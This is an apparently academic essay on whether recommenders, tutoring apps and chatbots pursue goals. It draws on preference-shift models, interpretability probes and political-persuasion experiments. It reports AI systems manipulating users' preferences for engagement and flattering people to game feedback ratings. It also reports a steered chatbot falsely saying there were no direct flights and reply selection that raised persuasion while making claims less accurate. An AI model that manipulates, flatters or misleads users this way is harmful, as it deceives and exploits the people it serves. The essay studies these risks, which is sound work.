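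Platforms can certainly influence users. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to displayed content affected people's behaviour, moods and beliefs, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. To test Russell's claim, a platform could randomly assign people to recommenders with short or long horizons, then show everyone the same random selection of items and compare how well a new predictor forecasts each group's choices. The test would need to include people who had stopped using the service, because otherwise a change in who stayed could look like a change in individuals. Greater predictability would not prove manipulation, since people also become more predictable when they discover what they like. Ashton and Franklin argue that we can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones by learning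 which preferences people want to have.

Some evidence suggests that deployed recommenders look ahead. Carroll and colleagues say that reinforcement learning work led by YouTube, Meta and others significantly improved real-world performance, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning systems. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, and they don't establish how far ahead the systems looked or whether they gained anything by changing users. X's published score, by contrast, adds up predicted reactions to a single post.

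A platform can favor later user responses even if its software scores only the next one. Chai's developers, for example, measured how many users came back as well as how long they talked. If a company tests several versions of a system and keeps whichever brings the most people back, it does by hand what population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The version it keeps may get fewer clicks today in exchange for more visits next month. The goal of getting those visits then belongs more plausibly to the company and its software together than to the software alone.

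## Whether a system can have a goal with no fixed endpoint

A company that wants visits next month will want more the month after, and the study app can always seek another message. Some people deny that such aims are goals because they think a goal must be reachable.

An aim can lack an endpoint in three ways, and the objection is stronger against some than others. The system may have to maintain a condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at its set point. It may follow a target that moves independently of it, as a tutor does when a learner keeps improving. Or its own outputs may move the target, as when a feed changes what its users want to see.

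### Finishing and keeping going

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, contrasts processes that have to stop at some point, such as losing weight, with activities that are complete at every moment and need not stop, such as living well. Someone who is building a house has not yet built it, but someone who is seeing a house has already seen it. He thinks activities like seeing still have an end, or purpose, which is present in them from the start. Murphy, in *Aristotle's Κινησις-Ενεργεια Distinction and the Ends of Human Action*, reads him as holding that both kinds of human action are directed at some goal.

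Aristotle counts learning as a process that finishes and understanding as an activity with no built-in endpoint. By that standard, teaching someone a theorem is a task an app can finish, unlike keeping a learner calm. The app that seeks messages is more like a builder who finishes one house and starts the next. Each message completes one attempt, but the series of attempts has no endpoint.

Programmers of software agents make a similar distinction. A delivery robot may have the achievement goal of delivering a parcel, which ends when the parcel arrives, and the maintenance goal of keeping its battery above 20%, which lasts as long as the robot runs. Some programs act on a maintenance goal only after the condition fails, while others act when they predict that it will fail.

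An achievement goal, such as delivering a parcel, requires a condition to hold at some time. A maintenance goal, such as keeping a battery charged, requires it to hold at all times. If a robot has no deadline for delivering the parcel, a log of its first hundred days could prove that it had succeeded but not that it had failed. No finite log could prove that it will always keep its battery charged, but one low reading would prove that it had failed, so a goal that can never be completed may still be easy to fail.

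### A tutor that never catches up

Suppose a tutoring program sets exercises at difficulty x, and the learner has a best level r, at which they would learn the most. After each session the program closes half the gap between x and r. Meanwhile the learner improves, so r rises by 1. The gap then follows the rule

next gap = gap/2 + 1.

If the gap starts at 10, it shrinks to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and eventually settles at 2. At that point the program closes half the gap after each session, and the learner's progress widens it again by the same amount.

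The program never reaches an endpoint, but it can do better or worse. If it closed a quarter of the gap each session, it would settle 4 levels behind the learner, and if it closed the whole gap, it would settle 1 level behind. A program that also accounted for the learner's expected progress by adding 1 to every step would do better still, because the gap would halve each session until almost nothing was left. Even then, it would still have to raise the difficulty before every session.

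Now suppose that learners, rather than improving independently, get used to whatever they are given and come to want exercises one level harder, so r is always x + 1. The gap stays at 1, and a program that closes half of it raises the difficulty by 0.5 per session without limit. Even if a program closed the whole gap, raising the difficulty by a full level each session, the learner would still want one level more.

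The logs show the difficulty rising at a steady rate in both cases. An experimenter could tell the cases apart by holding the difficulty constant for a few sessions. The gap would grow by 1 per session if the learner was improving independently, and stay at 1 if the learner was only getting used to the exercises.

### A goal has to be able to fail

Finally, suppose someone defines the best level as whatever level the program chooses. The gap is then zero by definition, whether the program stays at level 1, jumps to level 100 or picks levels at random. An observer therefore can't predict what the program will do from knowing that it "aims at the best level".

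A commenter on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* similarly describes almost anything as a perfect optimiser of something. In this description, a screwdriver optimises passing on the turning force applied to it, and a rock optimises holding its molecules together and responding to forces "according to the laws of physics". A screwdriver can fail if its shaft snaps, but nothing a rock could do would count as failing to obey the laws of physics, so obeying them isn't a goal. Being able to fail is necessary for having a goal but not sufficient, since few people would say a screwdriver has one.

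The requirement should be that in some circumstances, even if not the actual ones, the system could do better or worse by the standard in question. With the learners who always want one level more, the gap is 1 whatever the program does, but the program would do better or worse with learners whose wishes didn't follow its choices. It is like a donkey following a carrot that hangs from a stick on its own harness. The donkey can't get any closer, yet it wants the carrot and would eat it if the string broke. Looking for cheese in a maze that has none also meets the requirement, but matching a level that the program itself defines does not.

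### Machines that kept readjusting

Machines with no fixed target, or almost none, existed long before recommender systems. In the late 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, which had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the currents in the others. While a magnet stayed near the middle of its range, its unit kept its settings. If the magnet swung too far, a switch gave the unit new settings, in effect at random, and kept doing so until the whole machine was steady. When someone reversed a connection, the machine went through new settings until it was steady again.

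The homeostat had a fixed range for each magnet but no preferred arrangement, so it is best described as having a maintenance goal with no fixed means of meeting it.

Musicolour, which Gordon Pask developed with Robin McKinnon-Wood in the 1950s, comes closer to having no target at all. It controlled coloured lights in response to live music. If the performer kept repeating the same kind of sound, the machine responded less, and the performer had to play something different to bring the lights back, so no way of playing kept them going for long. The machine only had to lower its sensitivity to frequently repeated sounds, though people often say that it got bored.

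An observer could still attribute a fixed goal to Musicolour: variety in the music. Similarly, the tutoring program's goal can be described as always matching the learner's best level, even though that level keeps changing. Many moving targets can be described as fixed if the observer defines them as a relation between the system and something else. Musicolour differs from the tutor in that it could not produce the variety itself and depended on a musician who adapted to the lights while the machine adapted to the music.

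### Learning with no solution to find

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize their field for treating learning as the search for a solution, after which learning can stop. A program learning Go, for example, plays a vast number of games until it plays well enough, then stops learning. The Markov decision process, the field's standard model of a decision problem, encourages this view because every such problem has at least one optimal fixed policy. Abel and colleagues want researchers to also study learning as endless adaptation.

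Sutton and Barto write in their textbook on reinforcement learning that an agent that tries to maximise reward need never reach a maximum. It only has to keep trying to get more. On that view, "as many messages as possible" is an ordinary goal, even though no number of messages would complete it.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, had already given endless learning a formal definition. They start from a set of simple agents called a basis, such as all the policies that one neural network could represent. A learning rule σ picks one member of the basis after each history h of actions and observations. An agent λ searches the basis if

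λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

for every history that can occur, which means that its behaviour always matches that of the member the rule has picked. The agent stops learning if, after some history, it behaves like a single member for ever. A continual learner never does. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

Their experiment used ten small grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step, the current world had a one in a thousand chance of being swapped for another, without any signal to the agent. They compared a Q-learning agent that kept learning at a constant rate with one whose learning rate shrank to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward on average, as they had expected.

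Whether learning ever ends depends on the basis, however. If the basis for the tutoring program contains only fixed difficulty levels, a good program keeps switching between them and never stops learning. If the basis also contains the rule "raise the level by 1 every session", a program that follows this rule has finished learning on its first day. Abel, Precup and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They argue that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because computing power and memory limit what designers can build. That is a fair defence of the definition, but "never stops learning" still describes a system relative to a list of things it might have learned.

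A system can keep learning indefinitely while its goal stays fixed. Each swap in the grid worlds changes which squares give reward, but the researchers judge the agent by its average reward throughout. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies continual problems by the scope of the changes and by what drives them. For the tutoring program, the learner's own progress or the exercises the program sets may drive the changes.

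*Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a drawback of constant adaptation called catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from earlier tasks as it adapts to new ones. A tutoring program that adapted to advanced learners could become useless to a beginner. If it is meant to teach learners of all levels, the latest session is a poor test of whether it is succeeding.

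### Keeping score against a moving target

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask whether standard tools such as regret still apply when there is no solution to find. Regret measures how much worse a system did than some comparator. For the tutoring program it is

regret = Σ |rₜ − xₜ| − Σ |rₜ − cₜ|,

where rₜ is the learner's best level in session t, xₜ is the level the program set, and cₜ is the level the comparator would have set.

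The simplest comparator is the best single level in hindsight. Suppose the learner's best level rises from 1 to 99 over 99 sessions, and the program is always 2 behind. Its gaps add up to 198. The best single level is 50, and its gaps add up to 2,450. The program's regret is therefore −2,252, and it would keep falling as the series ran longer, even though the program stayed 2 levels behind. A comparator that sets the right level every session is more informative. The program's regret against it is 198, or 2 per session, while a program that forecast the learner's progress would have almost none.

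A comparator that moves freely can also set a standard that no program can meet. If the learner's best level rose or fell by 1 at random after each session, no program could get its average gap below 1, yet the comparator's gap would be zero. Researchers often limit the comparator's total movement for this reason.

Regret, which measures how much worse a program does than an alternative, becomes ambiguous when the program's own choices move the target. If learners always want material one level harder than they are given, an alternative that matched the levels they had wanted would beat the program by one level per session. But if a program had actually set those levels, the learners would have wanted harder material still. When the comparison accounts for this, every program falls short by one level per session, so none has any regret. By that measure, nothing the program does with these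 learners is a success or a failure.

### When the system changes the preferences that judge it

People's preferences raise a more serious form of the same difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant's goal is to give Alice what she wants, it is unclear whether it should follow her earlier request or her later one. Worse, an assistant that aims to maximise her later satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well.

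To study such cases, they extend the Markov decision process, in which a fixed reward function rates every step. In their version, a person also has a "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and an action can change both the world and θ:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can get different ratings depending on how the person has changed. The problem is called normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach.

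They compare eight ways to decide which ratings count. The tutor example shows how much these can differ. Suppose difficulty comes in whole levels, the current exercises are at level 0, and the learner asks for level 1. After working at any level, the learner asks for one level higher. Without the tutor, the exercises would stay at level 0 and the learner would keep asking for level 1. The further a session's level is from the request that counts, the lower its rating.

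| Standard | Requests that count | Best plan for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one before each session | Climb one level every session |
| Myopic | The next one only | Climb one level every session |
| Final | The one after the last session | Hold any level above 0, then drop by one at the end |
| Initial | The first one | Hold level 1 |
| Natural shifts | Those the learner would have made without the tutor | Hold level 1 |
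| Constrained real-time | The one before each session, provided the tutor changes none of them | Stay at level 0 until the last session |
| Privileged | One that somebody has chosen as correct | Hold that level |
| Unanimous improvement | Every request the learner could come to make | Hold level 1 or 2 |

Under the final standard, the tutor makes the last session slightly easier so that the learner ends up asking for exactly the level they have been given all along, whether that was level 1 or level 100. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider this standard especially prone to manipulation because it ignores what the person wanted earlier. They see ordinary training on human feedback as close to this standard, since people rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, and flattery or a show of authority can affect the rating.

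Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly use the real-time standard. This standard can reward them for changing people, as in the simulated preference shifts described earlier. The myopic standard still permits influence that gets a good response immediately, such as clickbait.

Using only a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who endorses unhealthy thoughts, it may go on encouraging those thoughts when he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining may not solve the problem, because a person whose preferences have been locked in may express them again.

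The initial standard can even push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and to remain one while he is miserable.

Under the natural-shifts standard, people may develop only as they would have without the system, so the system cannot help them develop better preferences. If the system must leave preferences alone, its best plan is usually to do nothing. The privileged standard works if somebody chooses well, but the designers had hoped to avoid making that judgment.

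The last standard in the table is the paper's own proposal. The system may do something only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences that the person could reach, and among the permitted plans it must pick one that no other plan improves on for everybody. In the tutor example, level 2 is allowed because a learner who wants level 1 is no further from it at level 2 than at level 0, and learners who want harder exercises are better off. Level 3 is not allowed, because it would leave the first learner worse off than at level 0. Under this rule, the system raises the level once and stops, instead of raising it endlessly. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that when preferences conflict more sharply, the rule may also permit only inaction.

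A system can keep the same goal while it changes its users. Each of the eight standards separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, though some accept several plans, and the standard stays the same as the user changes. A recommender that scores clicks still aims for clicks after its users' preferences have changed. Changing preferences are a problem for the claim that a system's goal is to give people what they want, because "what they want" refers to different outcomes at different times.

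### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin proposed asking people which preferences they want to have. Alice's first request to her assistant expresses such a meta-preference, because it tells the assistant how to treat her later cravings. If the tutor's learner wants to become someone who asks for level 5, the tutor could raise the difficulty to level 4, where the learner would ask for level 5, and keep it at level 4. The learner's meta-preference would then determine where the increases end.

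Carroll, Foote and colleagues say that their model can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions rate a change from one set of preferences to another. They also show that some addition of this kind is necessary, because two problems can have the same mathematical structure even though people object to the influence in one and welcome it in the other, depending on what the numbers represent. A rule based only on transitions and ratings could not treat the two differently.

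But a system may also influence meta-preferences. If a few months of harder exercises make the learner want to become someone who asks for level 10, the endpoint has moved, and the designer again faces the question of which meta-preference should count. The designer can avoid this by relying on the wishes people had before they used the system, but that returns to the initial standard, which risks locking people into those wishes.

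### Practices instead of goals

*After Orthogonality*, Grietzer's essay in The Gradient, argues that rational people don't have goals, and instead take part in practices such as mathematics, friendship and art. It defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, in which good actions tend to bring about more good actions. For example, a good proof builds on earlier work and gives other mathematicians something to build on. Mathematicians want mathematics to thrive, but they promote it mainly by doing good mathematics.

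*Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* describes "praxis-based" values, which have the form "promote x x-ingly". Its examples include promoting peace peacefully and science scientifically. Grietzer also describes a decision rule for general virtues such as kindness. An agent adds two scores, one for how kind an action is and one for how much kindness it is likely to lead to in the agent's later actions. Both scores are capped, and the second has the lower cap.

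A tutor that valued good teaching could follow the same rule. Suppose the quality of the present reply counts for up to 10 points and the expected quality of later teaching for up to 3. A clear explanation might score 8 + 1 = 9. A duller exercise that prepares the learner for next week might score 7 + 2.5 = 9.5, so the tutor would choose it. A message that kept the learner coming back for months by frightening them about the exam could score no more than 2 + 3 = 5. The tutor would accept a slightly worse reply now for better teaching later, but no future benefit would justify the frightening message.

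Grietzer has a practical reason for caring about means in this way. When scientists spread their views by publishing research, those views go through a process that tends to keep good work and drop bad work. If they use bribery or propaganda instead, they bypass that process, and the outcome depends on whether they were right to begin with. Similarly, if a tutor that can influence what its learners value has a mistaken idea of education, it would do less damage if it acted on that idea only by teaching well.

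The claim that practices aren't goals depends partly on how "goal" is defined. The essay acknowledges in a note that one could still describe such an agent as maximising expected utility, though the utility function would look unnatural. On the account that ties goals to successful prediction, "it tries to teach well" may count as attributing a goal. The essay does rule out a goal that the agent could pursue by any effective means.

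It also leaves some problems unsolved. Grietzer says it is hard to decide which supporting actions belong to a practice, and asks whether an AI mathematician is still doing mathematics when it searches for papers, or when it turns the Earth into computers. He answers that general virtues such as kindness and honesty must govern every practice. A reader of *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, the newsletter post that carried the essay's opening, replies that if the nature of a machine is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. According to *Aligning to Virtues*, the main drawback of giving AI systems virtues as targets is that virtues leave more room for judgment, which makes it harder to tell whether training has succeeded.

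This drawback matters because, in Grietzer's account, what counts as excellence in a practice depends partly on how the practice has developed, much as the learner's wishes depend on the exercises they have been given. A feed could promote engagement engagingly, by showing people absorbing posts that made them look for more absorbing posts and judge every feed by how absorbing it was. Grietzer guards against this by requiring that excellence in a practice go along with many simpler goods that people can check separately, such as clear explanations and strong theorems. For the study app, people could check whether learners can solve an unfamiliar problem a month later without help. If they couldn't, the app would be failing as a tutor, even if its learners had come to prefer the way it taught.

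## Evidence from inside current models and from their behaviour

The study app has a separate predictor and score, so anyone who reads its code can see that it picks replies for their predicted effects. An ordinary chatbot writes replies with one language model and has no separate predictor or score, so any prediction of the user's reaction would have to be somewhere in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the chatbot flatters a user, it may have predicted that flattery would please them, or flattery may just be a habit from training.

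Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from a model's activations. They can also change the activations and see whether the output changes, which is called steering or patching. To show with these methods that a chatbot chooses replies for their predicted effects, they would want four findings. The examples below use an imaginary study app that consists of a single language model.

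| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| The model encodes the user's state | A probe can tell that the learner is unsettled |
| Changing that encoding changes the reply | The app stops teasing when researchers set the encoding to "settled" |
| The model encodes the effect each reply would have | A probe reads a 0.80 chance of another message for the tease and 0.65 for the explanation |
| The model ranks replies by that effect | The app switches to the explanation when researchers lower the encoded chance for the tease to 0.50 |

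A model could encode the learner's mood and use it without predicting anything. To follow the rule "tease unsettled learners", the app must detect the mood but need not represent the effects of teasing. A model could also encode the effects of its replies without using them to choose a reply, as a doctor may know what a patient would like to hear and say something else.

These findings describe how a model chooses a reply but don't explain how it came to choose that way. On Butlin's account, an app that learned to tease through reinforcement learning could have a goal even if it didn't encode any forecast.

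### User models inside chatbots

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a "user model" in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chatbot from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes to predict the specified attribute from the activations at its last word. The best probes classified new conversations with 94–98% accuracy. Accuracy was generally higher in later layers, which suggests that the probes weren't just picking up the wording of the conversation.

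To test whether these encodings affected replies, the team wrote 30 questions for each attribute, choosing ones with answers that might depend on it. They steered the activations towards one kind of user and then towards a contrasting kind, and GPT-4 tried to match each answer to the right user. With the best steering method, it succeeded 93–100% of the time. In one case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

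This is good evidence that the model encoded characteristics of its users and that changing the encoding could change its replies. It doesn't show that the model forecast how anyone would react. The model may have learned only that certain answers tend to go with certain kinds of users, and the false claim about flights doesn't seem aimed at any particular effect on the user. The researchers also chose questions likely to be sensitive and steered ten layers at once, so the effect in ordinary conversations could be much smaller.

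*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this work to 13 attributes in three newer open models. It compresses what a model encodes about the user into a smaller vector, and probes can read the attributes from this vector almost as well as from the full activations. To steer from one kind of user to another, it adds the difference between their average vectors,

Δv = μ_target − μ_source.

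It also includes a random baseline, which is a useful control because a strong enough push in almost any direction can change what a model writes.

The probes in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) come closer to measuring users' reactions. They detect whether someone in a conversation has been persuaded, along with that person's personality and the persuader's strategy. In artificial conversations, the probes detected persuasion in the last one or two turns, while in human conversations it peaked around the midpoint. But a model could recognise persuasion in a conversation without being able to predict how a reply it hasn't sent would affect the user.

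Researchers could look for a forecast by keeping the learner the same and changing only the draft reply. If the model is forecasting the learner's response, the probe's reading should change with the draft and match how real learners respond. Researchers would also have to rule out that the probe was making the forecast itself, for example by learning that people tend to answer questions.

### Replies to people in different states

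The attributes in Chen and colleagues' study change slowly, if at all, but the study app has to deal with passing moods. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tested whether chatbots adapt to such states. They sorted 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people into six psychological profiles, including "Distressed-Vulnerable" and "Driven-Assertive". Each person wrote three posts in different forums, and 94.7% of people had posts in at least two profiles, so a profile described a person's situation more than a fixed personality.

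The team then asked GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B 127 questions, once without a profile and once with each of the six. Adding a profile changed the replies, but the choice of profile made little difference (p = 0.054). Distressed and driven users got much the same answers, and Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind".

That label may be too strong. They compared replies using software that measures similarity of meaning. Their own example of good adaptation is a professor who gives an anxious student the same information in a more reassuring tone, and the software could easily miss that kind of change. The models they tested are also much less advanced than current ones.

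The results are still some evidence that these models did not choose replies by their predicted effects. If distressed and driven people react differently to the same reply, a system that ranked replies by predicted reactions should often give them different replies. Chen and colleagues' findings are compatible with these results, because an encoding can have a large effect when researchers amplify it and a small one otherwise.

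Harry and colleagues also tested three reward models. They gave each one the same GPT-4o replies, written without a user profile, and changed only the profile that accompanied them. The table shows how many standard deviations each profile moved the scores from those given without one.

| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 |
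| Skywork-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 |

Harry and colleagues argue that a reply should get the same score whoever receives it. This is hard to reconcile with their view that good replies adapt to the user. A generic reply may deserve a lower score when it goes to an anxious person who needs reassurance.

Their stronger objection is that ArmoRM and Skywork can't both be right about whether these replies suit distressed users better or worse. DeBERTa and Skywork also lowered the scores for distressed and driven users by similar amounts, so their scores may mostly reflect the presence of a profile. Developers who assume that a reward model predicts how a distressed person will take a reply could therefore train a chatbot on something quite different.

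### Looking for goals in activations

Other researchers have studied how activations relate to choices in much simpler settings than conversation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole maze as text, including the walls, the model's position and the goal.

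Arghal and colleagues first looked only at the model's moves. It chose the best move less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who watched only those runs might think collecting keys was one of its goals.

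The team then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, taken from before the model began to reason about its move. A small neural network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it reconstructed the walls imprecisely. A simpler linear probe did much worse.

With these maps, the researchers could check whether the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate, which they couldn't tell from the moves alone. On average, 58% of wrong moves would have been right, so many of them may have come from a mistaken picture of the maze and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

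The decoded maps are only a rough guide to how the model represented the maze. Averaged over maze sizes, 87% of its moves were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the decoded-map figure above 87%, but it also made it easier for a move to count as optimal.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that later predictions couldn't depend on earlier ones. It got the next move right 66% of the time from activations after reasoning, against 25% by chance. It got the next five moves all right 7% of the time from activations before reasoning, against 0.1% by chance. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probes were decoding a plan rather than solving the maze themselves.

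The team was less successful at changing the model's choices. They replaced some of its activations with those from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. Its moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or immediately before the move. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. The study gives good evidence that the model encoded its situation and some of its upcoming moves, but doesn't settle whether it used those encodings to choose its moves. The study also involved no user, so the moves the model encoded were not predictions of how a person would respond.

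An earlier project tried to detect goal-directedness itself. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy: picking one at random, or picking a reward function at random and finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. A classifier estimates the probability p that a given policy came from a reward function, and the policy's goal-directedness is

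G = p/(1 − p).

For example, if p is 0.8, G is 4. In simulated environments with ten states, reward-seeking policies tended to avoid staying in the same state, so whether a policy ever did this was one of the best clues for identifying them.

For language models, Xu and Rivera relied on an analogy. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others feedback on one random token per sequence. The sparser feedback stood in for rare rewards, which a system can get only by looking further ahead. A classifier trained on the copies' activations could also tell the two kinds of model apart when they were trained on a different mathematics dataset, and it placed models given feedback on ten tokens between the two kinds.

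This difference in training could therefore be detected in the activations, even on new data. But all these models had learned to imitate text, and it isn't clear why one that got feedback on fewer words would be more goal-directed. The method doesn't establish any of the four findings about users. Even if it worked perfectly, it would give the same result for an app that pursued messages and an app that pursued understanding.

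### Ability and its use

A chatbot might fail to get a reaction because it can't predict its users or because it isn't trying to get that reaction. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these cases by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given:

GD = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀).

R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the average performance of random choices, and R* is the performance the model would reach if it fully used its abilities. A model with limited abilities can still score 1 by using them fully.

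In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the available blocks with an unreliable instrument. The researchers separately tested how accurately it could estimate one block's height, then simulated the towers it would build with estimates that accurate. Most of the eight models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

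The same approach could help to show whether a chatbot acts on its knowledge of users. Suppose that an experimenter asks a language model which of the study app's three replies is most likely to get another message. It names the tease 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If it always sent the reply it named, 78% of learners would write again, compared with 66.7% if it chose at random. Now suppose that in normal use, without instructions to seek messages, 67% of learners write again. For the goal of getting messages, its score is

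(0.67 − 0.667)/(0.78 − 0.667) ≈ 0.03.

This model can predict the effect but hardly uses the prediction. A score near 1 would be harder to interpret, because a fixed habit of teasing would also produce it.

### Persuasion with an explicit scoring step

None of these studies shows a language model ranking its own replies by their predicted effects on a user. When engineers add a separate component that scores replies by those effects, we can tell from the design that the whole system does this, without using a probe. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built such a system and tested it on real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

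In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 at the start and end. In between, most of them talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The researchers had trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's view would move. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The table compares the results with those of the same chatbots without this selection.

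| Models | People in the whole experiment | Change in persuasion from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B | 27,605 | +2.32 points |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 27,605 | −0.08 points (not significant) |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 19,812 | +0.80 points |

Selection raised the smaller Llama model's effect on people's views from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o without selection. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped the commercial models less because their candidate replies were more alike.

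This system predicts each reply's effect and ranks the replies by those predictions, as the Chai chatbot system and PUMA do. The code alone can't show whether the predictions are accurate. In the second experiment, the commercial models' replies went through the same kind of selection at every turn, with no measurable gain in persuasion. Those systems still chose replies for their predicted effects, just as a person can try to persuade someone and fail.

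The team also tried training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, which was not significant, so copying replies that had worked was much less effective than choosing new ones by their predicted effect.

Information about the individual user made little difference. When the researchers gave some systems, including some of the reward models, details such as a participant's initial views, age and political leanings, the average gain was 0.43 points. A system can therefore rank replies by their predicted effects with little information about the user beyond the conversation, and a detailed user model is not strong evidence that a system ranks replies this way.

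Selection also changed the replies in ways that the score did not measure. The Llama models made about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The extra claims may have been a means of persuasion, since conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a side effect, because telling the larger Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The score also did not measure whether changes of mind lasted. A month after the first experiment, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

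A later set of experiments shows why persuasive results alone are weak evidence of this kind of selection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Chatbots shifted people's political views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had researched the issues and stood to win cash prizes. The researchers told frontier models to persuade people by giving them information, and their description of the method doesn't mention using a reward model to choose among replies.

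The chatbots' advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the chatbots to messages of human length, sent at human speed. This also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion among both humans and chatbots. Much of the chatbots' success could therefore come from following an instruction to provide facts, without forecasting a particular person's reaction. Researchers could test this by giving chatbots the goal of persuading people, but no advice about how, and having them talk to people who find long lists of facts off-putting. A chatbot that chose replies for their predicted effects should use fewer facts once it had evidence of how these people react.
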